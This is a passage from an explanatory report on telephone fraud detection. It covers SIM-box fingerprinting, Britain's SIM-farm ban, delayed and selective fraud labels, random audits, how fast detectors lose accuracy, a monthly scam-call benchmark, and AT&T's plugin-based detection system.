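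If it does happen, it wastes some tests and can also weaken the operator's other detectors, because operators use the cards they catch as labels to train them. Suppose fraudsters run 200 careful cards and 50 crude ones, and test calls find 45 of the crude cards and five of the careful ones. A detector trained on these 50 may learn to recognise only crude behaviour. If it catches all the crude cards and none of the careful ones, its recall is 90% when measured on the same 50 cards (45 out of 50), but only 20% across all the fraudsters' cards (50 out of 250).

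The same error can arise without any deliberate sacrifice, since crude cards are easier to catch anyway.

### Recognising the equipment

If a SIM box can copy a customer's behaviour, an operator can try to identify the machine instead. The IMEI is supposed to show a device's model, but anyone with suitable equipment can change it. *Preventing SIM Box Fraud Using Device Model Fingerprinting* (Oh, Ahn and colleagues, 2023) compared the IMEI with other information that a device sends when it joins the network.

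A phone must send the network messages listing its capabilities, including the radio frequencies and encryption methods it supports. These capabilities depend on its chips, antennas and software. Oh and colleagues found more than 31,000 details in these messages and kept 922 that were useful for identifying a phone's model, which together form a fingerprint. If a device identifies itself as an iPhone but has the fingerprint of a different device, the operator can refuse to connect it before it makes a call.

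This method resembles the radio fingerprinting that American operators used against cloned phones in the 1990s, except that it recognises the model of a device rather than an individual transmitter.

The researchers tested 102 devices in a laboratory network, including 85 phone models and six SIM boxes. With standard settings, 83 of the phones had unique fingerprints. The number fell to 77 after allowing for different settings and software updates, but the phones that matched each other had the same maker and chip. No phone had the same fingerprint as a SIM box. One reason is that the boxes had only one antenna for each radio, so they couldn't use several frequencies at once as most smartphones can.

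Oh and colleagues also tried to make SIM-box hardware pass for a phone. They bought radio modules of a type that many boxes use and changed the settings in every way the manufacturer's manual allowed. These changes could alter 383 of the details. Even if a fraudster could set all 383 freely, the remaining details wouldn't match any phone in the collection. The researchers assume, though, that fraudsters have no help from a manufacturer and don't build their boxes with the same chips as phones.

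Fingerprinting works less well for devices such as routers and trackers because their fingerprints are less distinctive. Two SIM boxes from different companies even had matching fingerprints. The researchers would therefore require these devices to register before making voice calls. A SIM box could still get through by pretending to be a registered device with the same fingerprint.

False rejections may be a bigger problem. In a further test with 30 phones, the system correctly treated 15 unfamiliar models as unknown, but it failed to recognise three of 15 familiar ones because their software had changed. An operator that blocked every unrecognised phone would have cut off those three owners. If an operator with ten million customers had the same policy and lacked fingerprints for 1% of their phones, it would cut off 100,000 people. Oh and colleagues suggest flagging such phones for other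 checks until the collection of fingerprints is more complete.

The fingerprinting researchers expect operators to keep up with new phone models because manufacturers send operators phones and software to test before release. Kouam, Viana and colleagues (2025) are less optimistic in *SigN*, because the underlying technical standards change about every three months and somebody has to study the changes by hand. The fingerprinting researchers have since said that they are testing their system with a major Korean operator.

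*SigN* proposes a simpler check for boxes that fake movement. When a phone joins the network, its SIM card has to answer an authentication challenge. If the card is in one place and the radio in another, the challenge and the answer have to cross the internet, which adds a delay.

In the laboratory, the phones took an average of 58 to 85 milliseconds to answer. SIM boxes from two manufacturers took about 1,640 and 2,120 milliseconds when their SIM cards were in another location, 23 to 29 times as long as a typical phone. Better engineering could remove most of this delay. But the standard requires at least two exchanges between card and radio, and the researchers estimate that these would still add about 115 milliseconds over the internet.

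Ordinary phones sometimes respond slowly too. The researchers drove one around the Paris region for three days and recorded 2,287 connections. Poor reception made little difference, but a few responses took around 200 milliseconds longer than usual. They therefore recommend that operators repeat the check at random times during the day and look for devices that are consistently slow.

The study claims almost perfect accuracy, but this rests partly on a test that compares the average delays of the two groups. Such a test can show that SIM boxes are slower on average, but not how many individual devices the operator would misjudge. The researchers haven't tried the method on SIM boxes working in a live network.

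The check also can't find a card that sits in the same machine as its radio. In the laboratory, these cards answered in about 72 milliseconds, just as cards in phones did. Fraudsters who want their cards to appear to move must therefore either fake the movement cheaply and risk showing a delay, or pay to drive the whole machine around.

### Britain's ban on SIM farms

Another approach is to make the machines illegal. In April 2025 the British government announced a ban on "SIM farms", devices that hold many SIM cards and can send thousands of scam texts at once. The Star's *UK to ban 'sim farms' used by scammers* (2025) describes the ban as the first of its kind in Europe and reports that criminals also use the devices to create large numbers of verified social media accounts.

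The *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which became law on 29 April 2026, creates separate offences of possessing and supplying a SIM farm. People who have a good reason or have made adequate checks are exempt, according to the Home Office's *Measures Impacting on Business*. Offenders face an unlimited fine in England and Wales, and one of up to £5,000 in Scotland and Northern Ireland. In July the Home Office published guidance for the police and the public, *Possession and supply of SIM farms* (2026), which also covers legitimate uses of devices with several SIM cards.

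The Stack's *UK moves to ban multi card SIM farms again* reports that some critics doubt the ban will achieve much, because many scam calls seem to come from abroad. This objection is weaker for SIM boxes than for other scam equipment. A foreign caller who wants to use a SIM box to appear under a British mobile number needs radios in Britain, where the police can seize them. Anyone diverting international calls to British customers needs radios there too. However, the SIM cards themselves could be kept abroad, and a fraudster who loses a gateway can buy another.

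The government planned to bring the ban into force at the end of October 2026, six months after the Act became law. It is too early to tell whether fraudsters will give up the equipment, hide it better or move it to another country.

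## How late and how reliably operators learn what was fraud

Almost every detector described so far depends on examples of past fraud for training or testing. Operators get these examples from analysts' verdicts, customers' complaints and unpaid bills. All three arrive after the fraud has begun, sometimes months later, and any of them can be wrong.

### From the call to the verdict

Before an operator can block a line for suspected fraud, the call record has to reach the fraud system, the system has to raise an alert, and an analyst has to investigate. The operator may not confirm that it was fraud until after the line is blocked.

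Becker and colleagues recall that AT&T's switches originally sent call records to the billing system on magnetic tape, and daily delivery was enough to produce the bills. Electronic transmission later delivered many records in real time, but records of calls made abroad took much longer. GSMA recommended that its 700 member operators adopt a shared system by October 2008 to cut that wait from 36 hours to four or less.

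An hourly usage threshold adds 30 minutes on average before an alert. AT&T's analysts reported the results of their investigations at the end of each day. Investigations in online commerce take from minutes to days, according to a 2021 study from the travel company Booking.com (Tax, de Vries and colleagues, *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce*). An analyst who suspects that someone has broken into a company's switchboard may leave a voicemail and wait for the company to call back before imposing a block.

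If no alert goes off, operators usually can't confirm fraud until the monthly bill, or until the end of the 60 to 90 days that AT&T normally gave a new customer who didn't pay. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026), which covers fraud on online platforms, also reports a delay of weeks to months for reliable labels.

The fraud continues until the operator blocks it. Waiting for a confirmed label after that causes no direct loss, but the operator can't use the case to train or test a detector until the label arrives.

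### What the delay costs

If a fraudster uses a line at a steady rate, then

loss = cost of the fraud per hour × hours until the block

Suppose a cloned phone makes 60 minutes of calls a day. At $0.40 a minute, Fawcett and Provost's estimate for New York, this costs $24 a day, or $1 an hour. The table compares an operator that waits for customers to complain about their bills with one that reviews alerts the same day. The usage and waiting times are illustrative, except for the 30 minutes for an hourly threshold and the 15 days, which is the average wait for a monthly bill.

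| Stage | Detection by bill | Same-day review |
|---|---|---|
| Data arrival | 15 days | Immediate |
| Complaint or alert | 7 days | 30 minutes |
| Investigation | 12 hours | 8 hours |
| Block | 12 hours | 1.5 hours |
| **Total delay** | **23 days** | **10 hours** |
| **Loss** | **$552** | **$10** |

Same-day review saves $542 on this line, enough to pay for 108 false alarms at $5 each.

Speeding up one stage helps most when the others are already fast. If the clone is roaming, the loss under same-day review rises from $10 to $46 when its records take 36 hours to arrive, but only to $14 when they take four hours. An operator that relies on the bill would gain almost nothing from faster roaming records, because the bill still goes out once a month.

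The weakest assumption here is that the rate is steady. A fraudster who expects to lose the line within a day will try to sell as many calls as possible before then, so halving the delay may not halve the loss.

Delay also complicates comparisons between detectors. Fawcett and Provost counted a loss for every day of fraud a detector missed, but they acknowledge that a real operator would lose nothing more after the first correct alarm. If one detector flags only the first day of a five-day fraud and another flags only the last, both have a recall of 20% when measured by days, but the second lets the fraud run four days longer.

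### The bill as a check on missed fraud

The bill is a slow detector, but it covers every customer whose account a fraudster has used. Becker and colleagues call it a "great safety net". AT&T tracked complaints about incorrect charges to roughly estimate how much fraud its detectors had missed, which its own alerts couldn't show.

Turning complaints into an estimate requires a further number:

missed cases = complaints / share of victims who notice and complain

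Fifty complaints about fraud that the detectors missed would mean 100 missed cases if half of the victims complain, but 1,000 if only one in 20 does.

The best evidence on this share comes from "cramming", in which outside companies add charges for unwanted services to people's telephone bills. According to the FCC's 2011 fact sheet *Cramming*, perhaps one victim in 20 is aware of the charges. In one investigation, only 20 of 17,384 customers had used the service they were billed for.

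Even victims who notice may not tell the telephone company. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Unauthorized Charges on Telephone Bills* (2011) covers a group of related vendors over eight months in 2010, when more than 200,000 people called them to cancel services that they didn't understand, remember or authorise. Telephone companies forwarded about 2,750 complaints to these vendors in that time, or one for every 73 callers. Some callers may have forgotten a genuine order, but the telephone companies clearly heard about very few of the problems. The report quotes a judge who criticised regulators for relying on the "dubious assumption" that customers scrutinise their bills every month.

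Customers probably notice cloning more often than cramming. A cramming charge could be as little as $1.99 a month under a name like "service fee", while hundreds of dollars of calls to an unfamiliar country are hard to overlook. But Becker and colleagues observed that more customers never looked at their bills once billing moved online, so a drop in complaints doesn't necessarily mean less fraud.

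Customers can report scam texts much faster, since they don't have to wait for a bill. *An Overview of 7726 User Reports* (2025) analyses 1,202,859 reports that people in Britain sent to a service for suspicious texts over four months. They apparently sent them without much delay. In an average week, the service received about 66,800 reports on about 11,800 senders. Customers report whatever they find suspicious, so someone still has to separate the scams from ordinary marketing.

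### Faults in the New York labels

Complaints also supplied the labels for the New York data that Fawcett and Provost used to build their DC-1 detector. A customer who found strange calls on a bill phoned the company, and together they worked out the dates of the fraud. The company then credited the calls between those dates, seldom asking about individual calls but using rough rules to leave out those that were obviously the customer's own. If the two sides disagreed about the dates, the company usually accepted the longer period.

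This was a poor way to label calls, though it may have been a good way to treat customers. Suppose a thief makes 60 calls in ten days and the customer makes 40. If the company's rules exclude half of the customer's calls from the credit, 20 of the 80 credited calls are wrongly labeled as fraud. If the company also credits another five days, after the thief has stopped, 30 of the 90 credited calls are wrongly labeled. The database also contained some credits unrelated to fraud, such as those for wrong numbers.

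To clean up the data, Fawcett and Provost removed any credited call to a number that the customer had also called outside the disputed period. They counted a day as fraudulent only if it had at least five minutes of fraud, and discarded days with one to four minutes. They also waited two weeks before extracting the data, so that more of the recent fraud would be discovered.

Discarding days with little fraud probably made the test easier, because a thief who uses a line sparingly is harder to detect. Two weeks is also shorter than a billing cycle, so the last calls in the data might not yet have appeared on customers' bills, and any fraud among them could have been counted as legitimate.

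One fault came from the crediting process. In early experiments, the program found that a cell-site value of zero was a very strong sign of fraud. The people who supplied the database explained that crediting a call sometimes erased or replaced details in its record. The zero therefore appeared only after the company had decided that the call was fraudulent, so a rule based on it would have performed very well on old records but caught no fraud in live traffic.

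Fawcett and Provost found five or six such values and removed every record that contained them. Their program helped by producing rules that a person could read. A neural network trained on the same records might have relied on the zeros without anyone noticing.

### Fraud or bad debt

In subscription fraud, the fraudster receives the bill, so the operator can't expect a complaint. Its only evidence is an unpaid account, which could also belong to a customer who ran out of money.

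Gregson reports a rule of thumb that about a third of bad debt is really subscription fraud, but an operator can't use it to tell which accounts were fraudulent. If the operator writes off 900 accounts, about 300 of them would be fraudulent under this rule. If it trains a detector with all 900 labelled as fraud, about 600 of the labels would be wrong. If it labels them all as honest, about 300 would be wrong, and the detector would learn to treat those frauds as normal.

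Sorting accounts by hand doesn't fully solve this. In the Chilean study of new telephone lines, all the labels depended on one expert's judgement, so the share of fraudsters the neural network caught partly measures how well it agreed with that expert.

Becker and colleagues suggest that operators can often use the same tools to look for fraud and for customers who are unlikely to pay, since the operator loses money either way. This is reasonable for deciding which accounts to examine, but less useful for deciding what to do next, because a customer who has lost a job might agree to pay in instalments, while a fraudster has no intention of paying. Treating the two alike also makes trends hard to interpret, since an economic downturn would increase the number of unpaid accounts even if fraud stayed the same.

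### Cases that never get a verdict

Analysts have time to investigate only some alerts, and they rarely look at accounts that never raised one. According to *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022), which covers card fraud, the labels for transactions that analysts don't investigate depend on customers, some of whom seldom check their statements. Fraud that the detector misses and the customer doesn't notice goes into the records as honest use.

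*Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) points out that a company that refuses to open an account can never confirm whether the account would have been fraudulent. Suppose an operator turns away 100 applicants, 60 of them fraudsters, and records all 100 as fraud. Its records will show that every refusal was correct, and a detector trained on them will learn to reject people who resemble the 40 honest applicants.

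Researchers call these "selective labels" because the operator's own decisions determine which cases get a label. The problem is smaller when an analyst can phone an existing customer and ask about the calls, which usually establishes whether they were fraudulent. It is worse for new accounts and SIM boxes, where the person who answers may be the fraudster.

Selective labels can also keep a detector from correcting its mistakes. If it gives a new kind of fraud a low score, nobody investigates those accounts, so the detector gets no labels that would raise the score. Meanwhile, analysts keep confirming the familiar kinds, much as they would if fraudsters were deliberately letting their crudest SIM cards get caught.

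### Learning from late labels

Labels for fraud also arrive sooner than labels for honest use. *Evaluating the Efficacy of Instance Incremental vs. Batch Learning* (2024) notes that fraudulent transactions are discovered quickly, while companies mostly confirm genuine ones only after a fixed waiting period. Among last week's transactions, nearly all the confirmed cases would therefore be fraud. If an operator treated the rest as honest, it would mislabel any fraud not yet discovered.

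The simplest remedy is to wait, but then the detector learns from fraud that is weeks or months old. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) describes a compromise that combines two classifiers, one trained on investigators' recent verdicts and the other on labels that arrive later. The first can respond quickly to a new kind of fraud, but only if some cases have already raised alerts. The second also learns from fraud that customers reported. The operator has to maintain both and choose how much weight each gets in the final score. Weights that work well while fraud is stable may give too little influence to recent verdicts when a new scheme appears.

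An operator can also estimate how many labels are still to come. If customers have usually reported 40% of fraud within two weeks, 30 reports about calls made two weeks ago suggest about 75 cases in all. Tax and colleagues mention more elaborate methods that model the expected delay for each case. Any of these estimates can be wrong if customers take longer to notice a new kind of fraud.

### Random audits and what they cost

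None of these methods provides labels for cases that nobody would otherwise examine. For that, the operator has to choose some cases at random.

*Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (Revelas, Boldea and Werker, 2025) studied how insurers learn about fraud from the claims they investigate. In the simulations, an insurer that always investigated the highest-scoring claims could fail to learn the true pattern of fraud, however many it investigated. An insurer that chose claims at random, with probability proportional to their scores, did learn it.

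When fraud is rare, selecting accounts for investigation in proportion to their fraud scores can find far fewer frauds than investigating only the high-scoring accounts. Suppose an operator has 10,000 accounts and can investigate 100. Its detector correctly gives 200 accounts a 30% chance of being fraudulent and the rest a 1% chance. If analysts investigate only high-scoring accounts, they find about 30 frauds. If they select accounts in proportion to the scores, about 62 of the 100 investigations go to low-scoring accounts, and they find about 12 frauds.

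Reserving ten investigations a day for accounts chosen completely at random would mean missing fewer frauds, as the analysts would still find about 27. But if a new scheme affects 1 account in 1,000, ten random checks a day would take about 100 days on average to find the first case.

Random investigations can find fraud that the detector missed, but they can't show whether the accounts it blocked were fraudulent. To find that out, Tax and colleagues describe using a control group, a small random share of transactions that the company always approves. The company gets unbiased labels but knowingly lets some fraud through. It could lose less money by choosing mainly low-value transactions for the group, but the group would then no longer represent high-value ones.

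*When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) examines how much work random audits create, using payment and blockchain records with simulated audits. In Deng's system, a company may approve low-scoring transactions automatically only if audits show that few of them are fraudulent. Analysts review the transactions the company can't yet approve automatically and audit a random share of those it can.

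On one set of online payments, with labels arriving three days late, analysts had to review 27.0% of all payments when the audit rate was 5%. Raising the audit rate to 10% reduced that share to 23.2%, because the extra evidence allowed the company to automate more approvals. At audit rates of 20% and 30%, the share rose to 29.5% and 37.6%, because the audits used up the time that automation had saved. Longer delays made automation harder to justify. On the blockchain data, with an audit rate of 20%, the company could automate 75.3% of transactions when labels were immediate, but only 42.4% when they arrived seven time steps late.

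Audits also describe only the past. Deng proves that old labels alone can't guarantee anything about today's fraud rate. Imagine two companies with identical records up to now. Today, every payment that the first company approves automatically is honest, and every one that the second approves is fraudulent. Any method would give both companies the same answer, because it has the same data to work with, so it can't be right for both. A company can get around this only by assuming a limit on how fast the fraud rate can rise. Then

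highest possible fraud rate today = upper estimate from audits + (maximum daily rise × average age of audits in days)

In one example, 6,643 audits with an average age of 15.21 days found 85 frauds, or 1.28%. The upper estimate, allowing for chance, was 1.906%, just below the company's limit of 2%. With audits that old, a rise in the fraud rate of more than about 0.006 percentage points a day would put the estimate over the limit. In the example, the assumed rise was zero, and the actual fraud rate among the payments approved that day was 1.48%.

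Such an assumption is risky when fraudsters look for whatever the company approves automatically. Deng also simulated cases in which the fraud rate had risen slightly above the limit. When the company assumed no rise, the method wrongly allowed automatic approval in up to 99.96% of trials, compared with at most 4.06% when it assumed the correct rise.

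## How fast detectors lose accuracy

Deng's method requires an assumption about how fast fraud can rise. Past experience would be the natural source, but there appears to be no published figure for how quickly telephone fraud detectors in general lose accuracy.

Operators have kept such figures private. Fawcett and Provost report that fraud departments carefully protected information about how much fraud they had and how well they detected it, and that vendors guarded the details of their systems as trade secrets. Published loss totals are a poor substitute because they also depend on prices, industry growth and the other opportunities open to fraudsters.

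Most academic studies test a detector on a single period. *A Machine Learning Approach To Prevent Malicious Calls Over Telephony Networks* (2018), for example, used nine billion call records and reported stopping up to 90% of otherwise unpreventable malicious calls with a precision above 99.99%. The records cover three months, so they can't show how well the detector would have worked a year later. The 2024 SIM-box simulation compared results across kinds of fraud but not across months. The New York PINs, which worked for about a year at most, are one case with known dates of a defence losing its effect, but several defences were operating there at once.

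### Blocklists tested on the next day's calls

The best time-ordered evidence is about blocklists, lists of numbers that have made unwanted calls. A phone or network can use a blocklist to block further calls from these numbers or warn the person answering.

Pandit, Perdisci and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Measuring the Effectiveness of Telephony Blacklists*, built several blacklists from data for February to June 2016. One source was a honeypot, about 58,000 telephone numbers that a company kept to record unwanted calls. The researchers made a list from the first month of calls and tested it on the next day's calls. They then repeated this daily, adding each tested day's calls to the data before rebuilding the list.

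On average, the list blocked more than 55% of the next day's calls. It could not have blocked them all, because at least 40% of the numbers that called on any day had never called the honeypot before.

These results show how well a list works when it is updated daily, but not how quickly an unchanged list would decay. Pandit and colleagues ran a test closer to that question, removing numbers that had been silent for 10, 15 or 30 days from a list based on online complaints. The share of complaints that the list would have prevented fell by about 1% to 15%, depending on the period, so most of the list's value came from recently active numbers. Some of those numbers may have been calling for months, though, in which case an old list would have included them too.

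The largest decline was sudden. The complaint-based list had been preventing 50% to 60% of the next day's complaints, but that share fell sharply in the weeks before the American tax deadline of 15 April. Most complaints now concerned new numbers, and many described callers claiming to be from the tax authority. Pandit and colleagues suspect a large new scam that used false caller numbers. Because performance was stable before it dropped, an average rate of decline would describe it poorly.

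The researchers' lists also worked better against some scams than others. They blocked an average of 84% of calls offering free cruises and 70% of those selling Google business listings. The tax and technical-support scams changed numbers more often, but the lists would still have prevented over 60% of complaints about them.

*Characterizing Robocalls with Multiple Vantage Points* (Prasad, Nahapetyan and Reaves, 2024) found similar limits. It calculated that blocking numbers already seen at the same honeypot would stop 42.6% of calls at one honeypot and 55.3% at another, while lists from a different source would stop at most 9.8% to 21.1%. An operator that tested a list on its own network and later used it on another could therefore see the list lose most of its value, even if it had not gone out of date.

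In the same study, the share of unwanted calls at one honeypot with no STIR/SHAKEN signature fell from 38.5% in 2021 to 20.7% in 2024. As a rough estimate, a rule that flagged every unsigned call would have lost almost half its recall in about two and a half years. Prasad and colleagues attribute the growth in signed robocalls to callers adapting to the system. But regulators were also requiring more providers to sign calls, so some robocallers probably gained signatures without changing anything.

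Even among robocallers, there may be no typical rate of change. The callback numbers in recorded messages stayed in use for an average of 88 days, with a standard deviation of 219 days. If these numbers had disappeared at a constant rate, the average and standard deviation would be about equal. The much larger standard deviation suggests that many numbers disappeared quickly while a few lasted far longer than average.

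### Four changes that look alike

In the earlier example of an operator with a million accounts, the detector's precision fell from 8.3% to 4.3% when half the fraudsters moved to a competitor. Three other changes, including evasion, would have the same effect.

| Change | Frauds caught | Frauds missed | False alarms | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 100 | 9,990 | 90% | 8.3% |
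| Half of the detected fraudsters learn to evade the detector | 450 | 550 | 9,990 | 45% | 4.3% |
| Fraud falls by half everywhere | 450 | 50 | 9,990 | 90% | 4.3% |
| Honest customers' habits change, doubling false alarms | 900 | 100 | 19,980 | 90% | 4.3% |
| Half of the fraudsters move to another operator | 450 | 50 | 9,990 | 90% | 4.3% |

The operator can't tell from its alerts alone whether fraudsters are evading its detector, have moved to other operators, or are committing less fraud overall. Only evasion means that the detector has become worse. The operator needs information from other operators to distinguish the other two possibilities, because even complete knowledge of its own accounts wouldn't be enough.

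Changes in customers can make a model less accurate even when nobody is trying to evade it, though these changes at least show up as extra alerts. *From Network Experience to Subscriber Retention* (2026) tested a mobile operator's model for predicting which customers would leave. As the six-month test period moved forward a month at a time, the model met its targets for no more than two periods. In the second period, precision fell sharply at the unchanged threshold, while recall hardly moved. The usual measures of change in the input data did not explain the fall.

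*LAMDA* (2025) trained malware detectors on Android apps from two early years and tested them on apps from as late as 2025. The detectors' overall scores declined, but their false-alarm rate stayed low and stable, probably because harmless apps changed less than malicious ones.

*Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (Sethi and Kantardzic, 2018) identifies three signs that an adversary is causing a detector's decline: only the malicious cases change, how they change depends on the detector in use, and the change makes that detector perform worse. An operator could look for these signs by checking whether newly discovered frauds cluster just below the detector's thresholds, but it would first have to find those frauds through complaints or random audits.

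The speed of a change is a less reliable clue to its cause. Tax and colleagues observe that fraudsters usually shift gradually towards the attacks that succeed, while changes to a company's own service tend to have sudden effects. But the drop before the tax deadline was also sudden, and a new scam probably caused it.

Displacement can also make enforcement look more successful than it was. Prasad and colleagues found that about 99% of the robocall campaigns targeted by one US Federal Trade Commission project stopped afterwards. But they defined a campaign as a set of calls playing the same recording, so a gang that switched to a new recording would count as one campaign ending and another beginning. Some surviving campaigns had spread their calls across as many as ten providers, each of which might have seen only a small part of the traffic.

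An operator can lower a detector's recall by improving an earlier defence, as Tax and colleagues describe for online shops. Suppose 600 careless fraudsters and 400 careful ones open accounts, and the detector catches 95% of the careless and 50% of the careful. It catches 770 of the 1,000, a recall of 77%. A new identity check then turns away 500 of the careless ones. The detector now catches 295 of the remaining 500, so its recall has fallen to 59%, even though it misses 205 fraudsters instead of 230.

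### DC-1 and a changing amount of fraud

Fawcett and Provost separately tested one of these changes, the change in the level of fraud. They reported that this level varied dramatically from month to month in New York because both the operator and the thieves kept changing how they worked.

One DC-1 detector stayed tuned for a mix in which 20% of account-days were fraudulent, while another reset its alarm threshold for each new mix. Across mixes ranging from 25% fraud down to 1%, the retuned detector consistently cost less per account-day, and its advantage grew as the share of fraud moved further from 20%.

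In a simplified example, a sensitive setting catches 90% of fraudulent days and raises false alarms on 5% of honest ones, while a stricter setting catches 60% and raises false alarms on 0.5%. As in DC-1's main test, an average day of missed fraud costs $18.11 and a false alarm costs $5.

| Share of fraudulent account-days | Cost per 1,000 account-days, sensitive setting | Cost per 1,000 account-days, strict setting |
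|---|---|---|
| 20% | $562 | $1,469 |
| 1% | $266 | $97 |

If the operator keeps the sensitive setting after fraud falls to 1%, it pays nearly three times as much as it needs to. This happens even though the detector is no worse at detecting fraud and still catches 90% of it.

Fawcett and Provost tested DC-1 by changing only the amount of fraud, not the thieves' calling patterns. The test therefore measured the cost of an outdated threshold and can't show how quickly recall falls when thieves respond to a detector. The researchers expected such responses to make retraining even more valuable.

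### Detection half-life

A simple model shows how decay interacts with late labels and infrequent retraining. The detection half-life, *h*, is the number of days it takes for an unchanged detector's recall to fall by half. If *R*₀ is the detector's recall on fraud that is as recent as its training data, then after *a* days

recall = *R*₀ × 2^(−*a*/*h*)

Labels arrive *d* days late, so even a newly retrained detector knows only about fraud that is at least *d* days old. If the operator retrains it every *T* days, the newest fraud it has learned from is *d* + *T* days old by the time of the next retraining. Averaging recall over this cycle gives

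average recall = *R*₀ × *h* / (*T* × ln 2) × (2^(−*d*/*h*) − 2^(−(*d*+*T*)/*h*))

where ln 2 is about 0.693. The table uses an *R*₀ of 0.9.

| Half-life (*h*) | Label delay (*d*) | Retraining interval (*T*) | Average recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 30 days | 30 days | 0.54 |
| 60 days | 30 days | 7 days | 0.61 |
| 60 days | 7 days | 30 days | 0.70 |
| 60 days | 7 days | 7 days | 0.80 |
| 15 days | 30 days | 30 days | 0.12 |
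| 365 days | 30 days | 30 days | 0.83 |

Getting labels 23 days sooner helps more than shortening the retraining interval by 23 days, because it makes the detector's training data 23 days fresher throughout the cycle, rather than 11.5 days fresher on average. With a 60-day half-life and labels that arrive 30 days late, even constant retraining could not raise recall above 0.64.

All these numbers are illustrative. The half-life makes the biggest difference in the table, but nobody seems to have measured it for telephone fraud.

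Real decay may come in steps, as it did before the tax deadline. Recall might then stay at 0.9 for months and fall to 0.2 when fraudsters find a way around the detector. The operator waits *d* days for the first labels and, on average, another *T*/2 days for the next retraining. With both *d* and *T* at 30 days, recall stays low for about 45 days. Changing only the retraining interval to seven days cuts this to 33.5 days, while changing only the label delay to seven days cuts it to 22. Faster labels still help more, but retraining while recall is steady achieves nothing.

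The model also assumes that the labels include the new fraud and that retraining on them restores the detector's original recall, but either assumption may be wrong. Sethi and Kantardzic describe attackers who learn enough about honest behaviour to copy it almost perfectly. A detector that uses the same information can't then separate them from honest users, even after retraining, so the operator has to find something new to measure.

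### How to measure decay

To test a detector properly, researchers train it on earlier cases and test it on later ones. If they shuffle a whole year's records before dividing them, the detector may be trained on a December scheme and then tested on cases from March, so its score may overstate how well it would have done in March. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) adds that data from a single moment cannot show change over time, however researchers divide them. To measure how fast accuracy falls, researchers need several later test periods, preferably with recall and false alarms reported separately for each period.

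The operator should also keep a frozen copy of the old detector and run it beside the new one on the same cases. If only the old one gets worse, retraining on recent data is helping. If both get worse, retraining isn't keeping up, or something else has changed, such as the amount of fraud.

*Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) compared unchanged and retrained fraud models over four successive periods. The unchanged model's F1 score, which is high only when precision and recall are both high, fell from 0.27 to 0.20. Retrained models scored 6.4% to 9.5% higher than the unchanged one, which would put them at no more than about 0.22 in the last period. Retraining therefore recovered less than a third of the loss.

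During the steepest part of the decline, the share of fraud also fell from 3.49% to 3.13%. A lower share of fraud reduces precision even if the model is just as good at recognising fraud. But a change of that size alone would reduce an F1 score of 0.27 only to about 0.25 or 0.26, so most of the decline had another cause.

A frozen detector has drawbacks as a baseline. Once it no longer blocks anyone, fraudsters have no reason to avoid it, so it may do better in the comparison than it would if the operator were still using it. Tax and colleagues note that fraudsters occasionally retry old attacks to see whether they still fail, and a frozen detector may be especially good at catching these. The operator also has to investigate a random sample of cases, because labels that come only from the new detector's alerts would favour the new detector.

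Some detectors may likewise have done well because fraudsters were not adapting to them. *PP3D* (2025) describes a browser tool that recognises scam web pages by their appearance. It caught 97.8% of scam pages collected well after its training, with false alarms on 1% of harmless ones. This shows that a detector can remain accurate when scams change for reasons other than evading it. It is weaker evidence that the tool would stay accurate once scammers had to get past it to make money.

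Planted test cases avoid the wait for labels, because the operator already knows they are fraud. An operator could make 100 calls a month that imitate known fraud and count how many raise an alert. Repeating the same calls would reveal a broken data feed or a changed threshold, but to measure decay, some of the calls have to copy the newest methods. The sample also has to be large enough to distinguish decay from chance. A detector with a true recall of 90% would typically catch between 84 and 96 of 100 planted cases, so it could easily catch 92 one month and 87 the next without having become less accurate.

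Fraudsters may recognise such tests or avoid them. *Robocalls* acknowledges that the warning message its honeypot plays may discourage robocallers from calling the same numbers again. Fewer calls might mean that callers had learned which numbers to avoid. Honeypots can also become outdated. In 2020, a silent honeypot was enough to collect substantial audio, but some robocalls now wait for an answer before revealing their purpose. Prasad and colleagues found that an interactive honeypot, which responds to callers, got usable audio from 66.8% of calls, compared with 42% for a silent one.

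*TeleAntiFraud 2.0* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) is a test of scam-call detectors that is meant to keep up with such changes while keeping results comparable over time. Each month it adds a new set of 900 synthetic Chinese calls, 600 fraudulent and 300 lawful, based on summaries of recent fraud cases. Sets are never altered after release. A fraudulent call and its lawful counterpart can share the same people, opening and warnings of danger, and differ only in what the caller eventually asks for.

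Three simple text classifiers separated fraud perfectly from unrelated conversations and from ordinary service calls, but on these close pairs their average F1 score across the two classes was only 0.65 to 0.68. If someone tested a detector on the easier calls first and on the close pairs a year later, the lower score could be mistaken for a severe loss of accuracy over time.

The fraud F1 score can be misleading on its own, as in the first two monthly sets, for June and July. Two-thirds of the calls were fraudulent, so a program that labels every call as fraud scores 0.80. Of 27 model configurations, 11 did roughly this in June and 15 in July. Claude Sonnet 4, an older Anthropic model that worked from transcripts, went from a score of zero in June to 0.80 in July. Its accuracy figures match those of a model that labeled every call lawful in June and every call fraudulent in July, so it was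 no better at telling the two apart despite the higher score.

The June and July sets also use different scenarios and voices, which could change a model's score even if fraud stayed the same. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that two months of data are too few to draw conclusions about long-term change. As they release more sets, researchers could test one unchanged detector on all of them to see whether its recall falls steadily, drops suddenly or varies with the difficulty of each month's calls.

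## How operators responded

AT&T accepted that fraudsters would keep evading its detectors, so it tried to make new detectors quick to build. But better detection wasn't always the best use of an operator's money. A change in prices reduced some types of fraud more than years of investigation did, and operators found it cheaper to tolerate others.

### AT&T's collection of small detectors

Becker and colleagues explain that the statisticians who built AT&T's 1998 fraud system were originally supposed to supply only the customer profiles for a larger system that other departments would build. Those departments never built it, and the existing system couldn't handle the year 2000. The statisticians had to replace it by a fixed deadline, so they used simple tools, many of which they had written to test the profiles.

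The system relied on a database that held several years of calls. An analyst could retrieve a customer's last 2,000 international calls in under a minute, and a programmer could test a new detector on old calls before using it on live ones.

A program called the "streamer" read each new call record and passed it to a set of small plugins. Each plugin looked for one kind of call and copied a few details of any matches to a file. Other programs checked these files at regular intervals and raised alerts, often by applying a threshold. If fraudsters started calling a new group of premium-rate numbers, for example, a programmer could write one plugin to collect those calls and set a limit on how many each customer could make. This would affect far fewer honest customers than a limit on all calls.

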